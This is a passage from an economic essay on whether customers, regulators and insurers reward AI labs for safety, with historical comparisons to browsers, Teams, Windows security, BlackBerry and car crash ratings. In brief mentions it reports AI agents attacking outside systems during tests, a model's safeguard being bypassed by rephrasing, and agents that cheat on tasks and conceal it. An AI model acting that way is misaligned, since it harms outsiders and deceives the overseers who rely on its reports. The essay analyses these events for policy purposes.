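Anthropic's total sales show no such damage. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, which began about a month after the designation. In April it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data, as Axios reports. Anthropic had already been gaining on OpenAI for nearly two years, mainly because of its coding tools, so its lead isn't good evidence that companies rewarded it for its stand. Ramp's customers also include few of the large defence contractors that had most reason to drop Claude. To find out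 whether the dispute won or lost Anthropic business on balance, researchers would need to compare defence contractors with similar companies that sell nothing to the military.

### When the government acts as a regulator

In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly after their release. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic as saying that the order covered every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. The government later lifted the restrictions.

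The trigger was apparently a weak safeguard. Fortune (2026) relays media reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to Claude. The weakness did Anthropic serious harm without Amazon having to stop doing business with it.

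While the order lasted, Anthropic's sales of its best models fell to zero, which no group of dissatisfied customers could have caused. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. An order like this gives labs a strong reason to test their safeguards, even when the people at risk have no connection to their customers. But a lab can also face such an order for reasons unrelated to the danger of its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic fears its public positions on safety could bring it harsher enforcement than its rivals face. If so, being known as the careful lab is a political disadvantage on top of any commercial disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on safety.

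### Whether customers left after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside systems during a test, and Anthropic reported two incidents of its own at the end of the month. If buyers punish unsafe labs, some evidence of it should appear in the second half of 2026.

There is no sign that customers left either company in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter that included its incidents. OpenAI overtook Anthropic in spending through OpenRouter in September, and about two in five businesses on Ramp were still paying OpenAI in October. However, in a market growing this fast, total sales can rise even as some customers leave, and some companies may have postponed giving agents access to their systems.

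Customers had several possible reasons to stay. The harm fell mainly on outsiders, and the incident at OpenAI happened in a test, so a company using the product to draft contracts had lost nothing. Moving an integrated agent would have been expensive. Both leading suppliers had had incidents, so a worried customer had little to gain by switching between them. Some customers may even have found the labs' response reassuring. Any of these reasons would produce the same sales figures as indifference, so the figures don't prove that buyers were indifferent.

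The incidents did change the labs' own behavior. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). These fierce competitors both paused without any visible threat from customers, which the chain of argument doesn't predict. The pauses are easier to explain by fear of what the next model might do, concern about regulators, or the managers' own convictions. A lab also gives up less by pausing when its main rival is pausing too.

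### The delay and the release pause of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic took a more deliberate step when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The delay gives Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

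Amodei announced two other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The three measures give up different things:

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
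| Training delay | Six weeks on its next model | Continue other research and sell its present models |
| Release pause | Sales of new models | Use new models internally |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks of help from each new model | Sell that model, if its filters are ready |

The release pause is the most direct test of whether a lab will give up customers for safety. If it lasted more than six months, Anthropic would have no recent versions left to sell, and recent versions brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A pause of a few weeks would cost far less, especially since Fable 5.2 is still on sale. Because the pause depends on filters against misuse, it mainly protects people who aren't Anthropic's customers, so customers have little reason to reward the company for it.

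Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think it will do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments, improving existing models and preparing a better training run for January.

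The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but since the 14-day wait doesn't withhold any products from customers, they suggest that a measure's cost in sales is a poor guide to how long it delays automation.

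Two or three days doesn't fully measure the training delay's value, though, because postponing dangerous capabilities was not its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if the model arrives on the same day it would have without the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check how much of a sacrifice the delay is. One reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit should be able to tell.

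Investors showed no alarm at the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The shares had been volatile since the company went public, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Investors may have judged that six weeks would cost the company little, which would fit the lower estimate of $0.7 billion.

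Anthropic's shareholders also have limited power over such decisions. According to the prospectus, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. This structure lets management accept a loss that ordinary shareholders might reject, but it can't stop customers from leaving.

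### Practices that rivals copied

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". One lab shows that a careful practice is workable, and the others adopt it because they don't want to look worse. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

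At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, so some of the later frameworks resulted from diplomacy rather than imitation. Labs can also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic added its provision for less careful rivals six months before OpenAI added a similar clause.

Using outside evaluators may be the next practice to spread. Amodei writes that since he made his commitment in September, Anthropic has begun working with them and the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry.

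Amodei also describes how other companies come to copy Anthropic's practices. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He says something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but notably, he describes employees as a more reliable influence than customers. A researcher with offers from two labs can ask detailed questions about how each one works and knows enough to judge the answers. Such researchers are scarce, and one who hasn't yet accepted an offer has no software connectors to rebuild, unlike a customer changing labs.

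## What earlier platform contests show about security and lock-in

Labs have been selling AI to companies for only a few years, which is too short to show whether customers eventually leave a careless supplier. Older contests over business technology have had time to produce winners and losers. Internet Explorer against Netscape and Microsoft Teams against Slack mainly show how an integrated product can beat a stand-alone one. The history of Windows after 2001 and the fall of BlackBerry are better evidence about security.

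| Contest | What buyers went by | Difficulty of leaving | Did the more secure product win? | What changed the leader's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer and Netscape | Whichever browser was already there | Low for the browser, high for Windows | Unclear | An antitrust case |
| Slack and Teams | Inclusion in Office, video meetings | High for Office, moderate for chat | Security was not at issue | An antitrust case |
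| Windows after 2001 | The software that ran on it | High on PCs, lower on web servers | Windows led before and after it improved | Worms, complaints and fear of lost sales |
| BlackBerry, iPhone and Android | Apps and ease of use, once security was adequate | Fairly low | No | Companies' minimum requirements |

### The browser that came with Windows

In 1995 most people who browsed the web used Netscape's Navigator. Microsoft feared that programmers would write applications for Navigator instead of Windows, which would let customers switch operating systems without losing their software. The US government sued Microsoft over its response in May 1998, and Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson issued his findings of fact in November 1999 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006).

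Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By late summer 1998 each had about half. Microsoft gained largely through new users. Of those who started browsing in the second half of 1997, 57% used Internet Explorer and 39% used Navigator. Navigator could therefore lose share even if its existing users stayed, just as OpenAI seems to have lost share when companies gave new work to other labs.

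Both browsers were free by then, and switching took only a download, but the download was slow enough to deter most people. Microsoft relied on studies showing that people tend to use whichever browser is easiest to reach and then see little reason to change, according to an earlier part of the findings (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). In December 1996 the Microsoft executive James Allchin wrote that "once people are used to a product it is hard to change them" and concluded that Microsoft had to make more use of Windows.

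Microsoft already barred PC makers from removing Internet Explorer. It had also put browser code in the same files as operating-system code, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. After Allchin's message, it delayed Windows 98 until the next version of the browser was ready to include, although PC makers wanted the new system in time for Christmas.

Microsoft did not beat Netscape through integration alone. By late 1996 Internet Explorer had improved so much that the average user saw no difference in quality between it and Netscape's browser, and the judge thought Microsoft would probably have gained less ground without that improvement. But Microsoft's gains sped up months before it released a version that won many product reviews. The judge found that including the browser with Windows probably helped, and that Microsoft would not have overtaken Netscape within three years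 without its other measures, such as restrictions on PC makers and valuable favours to companies that promoted Internet Explorer. The case is therefore good evidence that a dominant supplier can use integration and restrictive contracts to beat an equally good rival, but weaker evidence about integration without such contracts.

The judge found that Microsoft's way of combining Internet Explorer with Windows had made Windows less secure, though he did not rank the browsers by security. A virus that got in through the browser could more easily infect the rest of the system. Even people who chose Navigator faced some of Internet Explorer's security risks, because Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer anyway.

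Some companies wanted one browser on all their machines so that they could apply consistent security rules, or no browser at all, but Microsoft sold no version of Windows 98 without Internet Explorer. Most buyers couldn't have known about the weakness. The judge observed that people choose software by what it does and generally lack the information to assess how its makers built it.

Microsoft settled with the government in November 2001 and agreed to let PC makers hide Internet Explorer and promote other browsers, but by then Netscape had lost to Internet Explorer. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 that year and did not release version 7 until 2006, after Firefox, a new rival, had begun to attract users, partly because of worries about Internet Explorer's security. The economics of switching costs would predict that a supplier neglects its existing customers until a challenger appears.

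### What Teams did to Slack

Microsoft launched Teams, a chat and meeting program for businesses, in November 2016 as part of Office 365. The suite had more than 85 million monthly business users, while Slack had just over 4 million daily users, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Slack With New Messaging Service* (2016). Three years later, Slack had tripled to 12 million daily users. SiliconANGLE's *Slack's shares plunge as Microsoft Teams passes 20M daily active users* (2019) reported that Teams had grown from 13 million to 20 million daily users in about four months. Stratechery notes that Teams then grew from 32 million users in early March 2020 to 75 million later that spring, as the pandemic closed offices.

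In July 2020 Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was "force installing" Teams for millions and blocking its removal, Fortune (2020) reported. Slack said that it wanted to be the 2% of a company's software budget that made the other 98% more valuable, and that Microsoft wanted the whole budget. Microsoft replied that Slack had suffered because it lacked video-conferencing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft accused of anticompetitive practices by Slack in EU complaint*.

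Both explanations may be partly right. Teams overtook Slack before the pandemic, so a sudden need for video meetings can't explain the change of leader, though it probably explains much of the later gap. Neither company attributed the outcome to a difference in security. The contest shows that a stand-alone product can keep growing and still fall far behind a bundled one, but it provides no evidence about how buyers weigh security.

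The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Microsoft in July 2023. A year later it reached the preliminary view that Microsoft had illegally tied Teams to its office software since at least April 2019, and that rivals' limited access to programs such as Outlook had added to Teams' advantage. In September 2025 it made Microsoft's promises to address these concerns legally binding, without ruling that Microsoft had broken the law (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*).

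Microsoft must sell its suites without Teams at a lower price. It first offered a gap of €2 per user per month for its small-business suites, and raised it to €3 after the Commission consulted other companies. For the main enterprise suites, Microsoft lists a gap of €8. When Teams had no separate price, companies saved nothing by dropping it. Now a company with 1,000 employees on one of the main enterprise suites saves €96,000 a year by leaving out Teams, and can put that money towards a rival product.

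Microsoft's other promises make it easier to use a rival. Competing programs can connect to Outlook calendars and to files in Microsoft's storage, and customers can take their messages out of Teams. Customers with multi-year contracts can drop Teams at each annual order. The pricing terms last seven years, and the technical terms last ten.

A company that wants to leave an AI assistant faces similar obstacles: a bundled price, connections to its other systems, and stored data. Regulators evidently know how to reduce these obstacles, but the process was slow in the Teams case. The promises became binding more than five years after Slack's complaint and almost nine years after Teams launched, by which time the software company Salesforce had bought Slack.

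### Windows after the worms

In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft's products. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers through flaws in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software, according to eWeek. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS.

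Few companies could stop using Windows on their office computers, because most of their other software needed it. Web server software was easier to replace, because visitors can't tell which program sends a web page and the free Apache server was already popular. The worms had therefore struck one of the Microsoft products that customers could most credibly threaten to abandon.

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. His reasons in the memo, which The Register published, were partly commercial. He warned that without better security, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of what Microsoft made. Much of the company's revenue then came from selling new versions, so even a customer that couldn't leave Windows could refuse to upgrade. A company that pays for AI by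 the token can also respond quickly by using less, while one that has bought an assistant in a yearly bundle will go on paying.

User complaints alone had not been enough to make Microsoft act on security. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing a demand its users had long been making loudly. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) traces the initiative to Allchin's reaction to an embarrassing flaw in late 2001. Allchin was the executive who had pushed to tie the browser to Windows five years earlier. Howard gives more credit to another executive, Craig Mundie, and to the engineers who had been finding the bugs.

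More than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped development for ten weeks to train, test and search the code for weaknesses, according to Microsoft (2003). If all of them stopped for the whole period, the company gave up more than 2,000 person-years of work. The next server system, Windows Server 2003, came with more than 20 services switched off or restricted, including IIS. Previously, Microsoft had usually switched a feature on if any customer might want it. The engineers would have liked to remove some old features, but they kept them, switched off, because customers still depended on them. Deep integration can therefore keep weak code in a product even after the supplier wants to remove it.

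The early results were good. In its first 320 days on sale, Windows Server 2003 needed nine security bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important, against 40 for Windows 2000 Server over the same length of time. The redesigned IIS needed one bulletin in two years. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, a Microsoft paper, describes how the company then made its new security process compulsory for most of its software, but the paper also calls firm conclusions premature. Bulletins are an imperfect measure, since a single bulletin can cover several flaws and many flaws remain undiscovered. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, hit Microsoft's software in 2003.

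Still, Microsoft, a market leader with heavily locked-in customers, made Windows much safer, and lock-in probably helped. Microsoft could stop work on Windows for ten weeks because no rival could have taken many of its customers in that time. It had been able to delay Windows 98 for the same reason, but it used that delay to fight Netscape. An AI lab whose competitors are a few months behind takes a bigger risk by pausing than Microsoft did.

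### The stolen key of 2023

The improvement did not last everywhere. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo.

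The hackers had obtained a digital key, created in 2016, that Microsoft's systems relied on to confirm that a user had logged in. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a large cloud outage, before it had an automatic method ready. A supplier that responds mainly to what its customers notice will tend to make this choice, because customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key does them no visible harm until somebody steals it.

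Microsoft, one of the biggest cloud suppliers, lacked security protections that other large cloud companies had, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Customers had little chance to act on this difference because they couldn't inspect how each company handled its keys.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the attack. It had set up its own alert using a detailed log of who had opened which mailbox, which Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The department's warning led Microsoft to the other 21 organisations. Its purchase protected many others who hadn't paid for it, so suppliers that sell such tools separately will sell too few of them. The board recommended that cloud companies include basic security logs at no extra charge, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped charging for some of them.

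The breach doesn't seem to have stopped customers from buying from Microsoft later. In Morning Consult's 2026 poll, its Copilot assistant was well ahead of rival products at the largest companies. Those companies may have judged that Microsoft had fixed the problem, or they may have found leaving too hard. Microsoft announced a new security programme in November 2023, while the US government's inquiry was under way. The government was also a customer, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from each role.

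### The phone that lost to less secure rivals

Research In Motion, the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry, is the closest precedent for a lab that sells itself on safety. In the 2000s the BlackBerry was the standard phone for governments, banks and law firms. It encrypted email between the phone and a server on the customer's premises, and let IT staff set security rules and erase a lost phone remotely. In 2009 BlackBerry accounted for about a fifth of the smartphones sold worldwide. Five years later its share was below 1%, and in 2016 the company stopped designing its own phones.

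The first iPhone, released in 2007, lacked most of what a security department required. But employees liked its touch screen and later its apps, and many bought their own and asked to use them at work. Changing phones was fairly easy because people replaced them every two or three years and a company's email stayed on the same server. Firms that had installed BlackBerry's server software had to write off some of that investment, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep them from switching. A court examined the browser contest but not this one, so it is less certain how much each cause mattered.

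A company that moved to iPhones very early probably accepted weaker protection. The gap then narrowed because the new phones improved. Apple added support for corporate email and remote erasure in 2008 and built-in encryption in 2009. From 2014 it encrypted most of the data on an iPhone in a way that even Apple couldn't undo. Google's Android improved less evenly because many manufacturers were slow to send out security updates. Protections that only companies used to buy eventually became standard on consumers' phones.

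BlackBerry's history shows the hopeful way safety differences can shrink, which is that less careful suppliers catch up. Apple had a reason to improve because many companies would not approve a phone below a certain security standard. Once iPhones and some Android phones met that standard, additional security won BlackBerry few customers, and it lost to its rivals on everything else. It found a smaller business selling security separately, including software for managing its rivals' phones. Microsoft now sells a similar product for AI, a console for supervising other suppliers' agents.

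If AI follows the BlackBerry precedent, a careful lab's methods may spread even if the lab itself fails, which would be good for customers. But BlackBerry's rivals copied features that companies could list in a policy and check on a phone, and a customer can't check in the same way whether a lab has tested its model thoroughly for dangerous behaviour.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Three of the four cases involve Microsoft, and all four are famous because somebody won or lost dramatically. They show what can happen, but not how often integration beats a safer product.

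AI markets also lack some of the features that helped earlier leaders. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) finds that three are mostly weak or absent in generative AI: products that become more useful as more people join, user data that steadily improves the product, and a price of zero. The researchers note that rivals soon matched OpenAI's early lead, but warn that the first two features could return as applications rely more on companies' own data. The spread of agents since they wrote in June 2025 makes that more likely. Several of the researchers have advised Microsoft on competition cases, and one has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

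The zero price matters especially for bundling. One more copy of Internet Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing, so it could give the browser away indefinitely. An AI assistant is much more expensive to give away to heavy users, because every answer uses computing power. Microsoft also owned both Internet Explorer and Teams, whereas Copilot uses models from two labs, and its success need not favour either of them.

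Rapid model releases make it harder for buyers to learn how safe each model is. Microsoft needed 320 days of security bulletins to show that Windows Server 2003 was safer than its predecessor. By the time an AI model had a record that long, most customers would be using a newer one. However, a lab can fix a model on its own servers for all customers at once, whereas Windows customers had to install each patch themselves.

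Buyers of Windows could also hardly miss its security failures, because worms shut down company servers and new ones appeared every few months. The theft of email in 2023 was harder to notice, and Microsoft failed to detect it without help. An AI agent that cheats on a task and doesn't mention it is more like the email theft than the worms.

The largest difference is in who suffers. Worms did hurt outsiders, since each infected computer went on to attack others. But the owners of those computers were victims too, and when they demanded repairs for their own sake, they also protected everybody else. When BlackBerry's or Microsoft's customers had email leaked or stolen, the harm also fell mainly on them and the people they dealt with. None of these contests involved a product that could work perfectly well for its buyers while causing a catastrophe for people who had never bought it. Microsoft's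 customers had also spent years complaining about failures they had survived before Gates wrote his memo, but people can't learn about engineered pandemics by living through several of them.

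## Ways to make safety count in the price

Microsoft's customers learned how insecure Windows was from repeated worm attacks. Car buyers can learn how safe a model is without being in a crash, because outside organisations crash-test new models and publish the results. Such ratings reveal quality that buyers can't see for themselves, but hidden quality is only one reason a lab earns so little from being safer. Harm to outsiders and the cost of switching suppliers need other remedies.

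### What crash ratings did to cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that American insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. Its engineers choose a kind of crash that kills many people and reproduce it with a dummy at the wheel. They measure the forces on the dummy and how far the structure pushes into the cabin, then give the car one of four grades, from good to poor, based on the results. Models that do well across the tests earn a "Top Safety Pick" badge.

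The grades correspond to drivers' risk of death in real crashes. According to IIHS (2025), when another vehicle hits a car on the left, the driver's risk of death is 70% lower if the model was rated good in the original side test than if it was rated poor.

Evidence that buyers respond to safety ratings is more mixed. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester did well in a new IIHS crash test and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, asked 550 dealers about their sales. Forester sales rose by 14% from the week before the announcement to the week after, and Patriot sales fell by 2%. These figures cover only two weeks and come from dealers who chose to give them, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its tests matter. In India, Modi, in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test*, reported that sales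 kept growing after best-selling models got zero stars. In YouGov's *Are you able to name what's factored in a car's safety rating?*, 59% of American drivers were unsure how the government had rated the car they already owned.

Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, have better data: monthly US sales of nearly every new model from 2013 to 2017. They found that the IIHS badge did attract buyers, who paid attention to it but not to the detailed grades behind it. In their simulation, showing buyers a precise score instead would reduce deaths by 7.4%. The reduction would shrink to 5.2% once carmakers adjusted their prices, because the makers of cars that turned out to be much less safe than buyers had believed would cut prices by about 10% to keep selling them.

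Carmakers responded more reliably than buyers did. After IIHS introduced a harder frontal test in 2012, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). A later test of automatic braking had a similar effect. Only three of the first ten small SUVs passed, but less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles passed, according to *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test*. The two groups contained different models, however.

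Some manufacturers improved only what IIHS measured. Its 2012 test struck the driver's side, so in 2016 IIHS engineers ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the next year.

### Softer bonnets

In the car market, injuries to pedestrians are the closest parallel to AI harms that fall on people other than the buyer. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has rated pedestrian protection since 1997, at first separately from the protection of people inside the car. Just Auto reported that, a decade later, 97% of the 34 models tested in a year earned four or five stars for protecting adult occupants, but no manufacturer earned four for protecting pedestrians. The European Commission called the industry's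 response on pedestrians "very poor" and expected it to improve only with legislation.

Cost doesn't explain much of this. A British estimate put the cost of the design changes needed to meet an international standard at €27 for a small family car and €47 for a large SUV. Buyers could look up a car's pedestrian score, but carmakers evidently gained too little from a high score to spend even that much.

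Euro NCAP then replaced its separate ratings with a single overall one, citing low pedestrian scores as a strong reason (Euro NCAP, 2009). Its Australasian counterpart went further in 2012 and refused five stars to any car that scored below 9.5 out of 36 for pedestrian protection. It raised that minimum to 18.5 in 2014 for most kinds of car.

Michael Paine and colleagues, in *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP*, found that the average pedestrian score rose from 7.5 in 2001–02 to 18 in 2011 and 25 in 2017. Australia never enforced the 2009 United Nations regulation on pedestrian safety, but most cars sold there were designed for countries that did. Since a car that only just meets the regulation scores about 18, Paine and colleagues credit the ratings with most of the improvement. They estimate that the improvement cut a pedestrian's risk of serious injury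 by 29%, though their abstract gives 21%.

The overall rating worked by tying pedestrian protection, which buyers wouldn't pay for, to something they wanted. When the mining company BHP began requiring five-star cars for its own fleet and its contractors in 2012, it was also buying pedestrian protection, whatever its reasons for the requirement.

A rating for AI could use the same method, provided it sets a minimum score for each kind of safety and doesn't just average the scores. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for reliability, 95 for data security and 20 for resisting misuse. Its average is 70, higher than that of a model that scores 65 on all three. If the top grade requires at least 50 in every category, the first model can't get it until its developer makes it more resistant to misuse.

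### What a rating for AI would need

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buys its test cars from dealers like any other customer. Testers of AI would need to use ordinary accounts, because a lab could otherwise give them a more careful version than the one it sells. They would also have to name the exact version and settings they tested, and test again after each change, because a lab can alter a model at any time without changing its name.

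Safety tests are easier to repeat for AI agents than for cars. The National Academies, which advise the US government, once criticised crash ratings for relying on a single test of each car, because one test can't show how much the score might vary. Repeating a crash test is expensive because it destroys another car, but an AI agent can attempt the same task a thousand times. Gray Swan's tracker already repeats its tests and gives margins of error.

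It is much harder to check whether a good score means less harm. IIHS can compare its grades with deaths because the authorities record fatal crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI failures, so labs and their customers would have to report them. Even then, differences between customers could distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues estimate that people in cars with a badge are about 22% less likely to die just because of how they drive. A model that cautious banks prefer might likewise have few accidents because of how the banks use it.

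Even a very good rating would cover only the models that testers can access, so it wouldn't show how well a lab guards its unreleased models. Testers also can't check under real conditions whether a lab's safeguards would prevent a pandemic.

### Certificates

A certificate is supposed to cover some of what a test of the finished product misses. An auditor examines how a supplier works and confirms that it meets a published list of requirements, so customers don't each have to investigate the supplier themselves.

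The two best-known certificates for AI cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, a company shows an accredited auditor that it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. The certificate doesn't measure what an AI system does. AIUC-1 applies to AI agents. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements, and testers attack the agent every quarter to see whether it leaks data or takes actions it shouldn't.

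AIUC-1 covers behaviour as well as paperwork, but unevenly. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in two of the certification's six areas, safety and society. Outsiders have the most at stake in those two areas. The supplier also decides which agent to submit and what counts as an agent, so the certificate may not cover what the customer bought.

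AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It wrote the requirements, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to be strict, but only about failures that their policies cover.

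Figures on how often buyers ask for these certificates are scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists AIUC-1 holders in its own registry, describes customers and procurement teams pressing suppliers to demonstrate AI governance, but gives no numbers. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for suppliers to get certified would be customers asking for it, then discusses why suppliers might get certified even without that demand, which suggests that many customers aren't asking yet.

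The certified company is also usually not the lab. ElevenLabs, for example, got AIUC-1 certification for its voice agents. A lab gains only if companies like ElevenLabs find that its model makes the tests easier to pass.

### Contract terms

A contract can make a supplier pay for failures that the buyer couldn't foresee, but software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes to about a year's fees. If a bank pays a lab $1 million a year for an agent and the agent's failure costs $20 million, a limit of one year's fees leaves the bank with at least $19 million of the loss.

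Suppose the bank negotiates a limit of $10 million. If the chance of failure is 4% a year, the promise costs the lab an average of $400,000 a year. A safer lab with a 1% chance can make the same promise for $100,000, so it can offer the bank a lower price. The bank doesn't need to know which lab is safer, because a lab that knows its own product is risky will charge more for the promise or refuse to make it.

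Labs offer some indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from particular claims. The most common covers copyright lawsuits. A large bank may be able to negotiate broader coverage, but a small company that accepts the standard terms online can't.

Audit rights and incident notice address hidden quality directly. An audit clause lets the customer inspect the supplier, though in practice this often means reading an outside auditor's report. A notice clause obliges the supplier to tell customers when something goes wrong, and is routine for leaks of personal data. A notice clause about model behaviour would have to require, for instance, that the lab report within three days of finding, even in its own tests, that the model hides its mistakes.

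Klein and Leffler's argument about honest suppliers shows why such notice could be valuable. If a notice clause made customers ten times as likely to find out that a lab had skipped safety work, a tenth as much profit would be enough to keep the lab honest. But this works only if the lab also fears that a whistleblower or an auditor will catch it breaking the clause. Customers also have no reason to bargain for clauses that protect only strangers.

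### How a premium can reward the safer lab

Insurance can give buyers a price to compare when they can't judge a risk themselves. Suppose the bank insures itself against the $20 million failure, and the insurer adds 30% to the expected loss for its costs and profit. The premium is $1.04 million a year with the riskier model and $260,000 with the safer one. The safer lab can therefore charge up to $780,000 a year more for its agent before it becomes the more expensive choice.

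An insurer is also better placed than the bank to learn which model is safer. With a 4% yearly risk of a failure, the bank would wait 25 years on average to see its first one. An insurer that covers 500 such banks would see about 20 failures a year if they all used the riskier model and five if they all used the safer one.

This works only if the premium depends on the model. If the insurer can't tell the two models apart and charges everyone for a 2.5% risk, each bank pays $650,000 whichever lab it chooses. An uninsured bank has a reason to prefer the safer lab, because it bears its own losses. Flat-rate insurance removes that reason, so it can do more harm than good.

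### What insurers offered and excluded

For most of the AI boom, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude them. But in January 2026, the company that drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The first removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for the advertising claims, which include defamation. The third applies to finished products and completed work.

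A lawyer told Jergler that by August, more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. In November, Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), thinks many companies have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if insurers worry about that risk.

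Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because a single flaw can cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire faulty production run, leading to thousands of claims. The insurer of the 500 banks faces the same problem. If the banks' failures are independent, it can expect to pay about $400 million every year. If a single flaw makes every agent fail at once, with a 4% chance each year, the average is still $400 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the agents fail.

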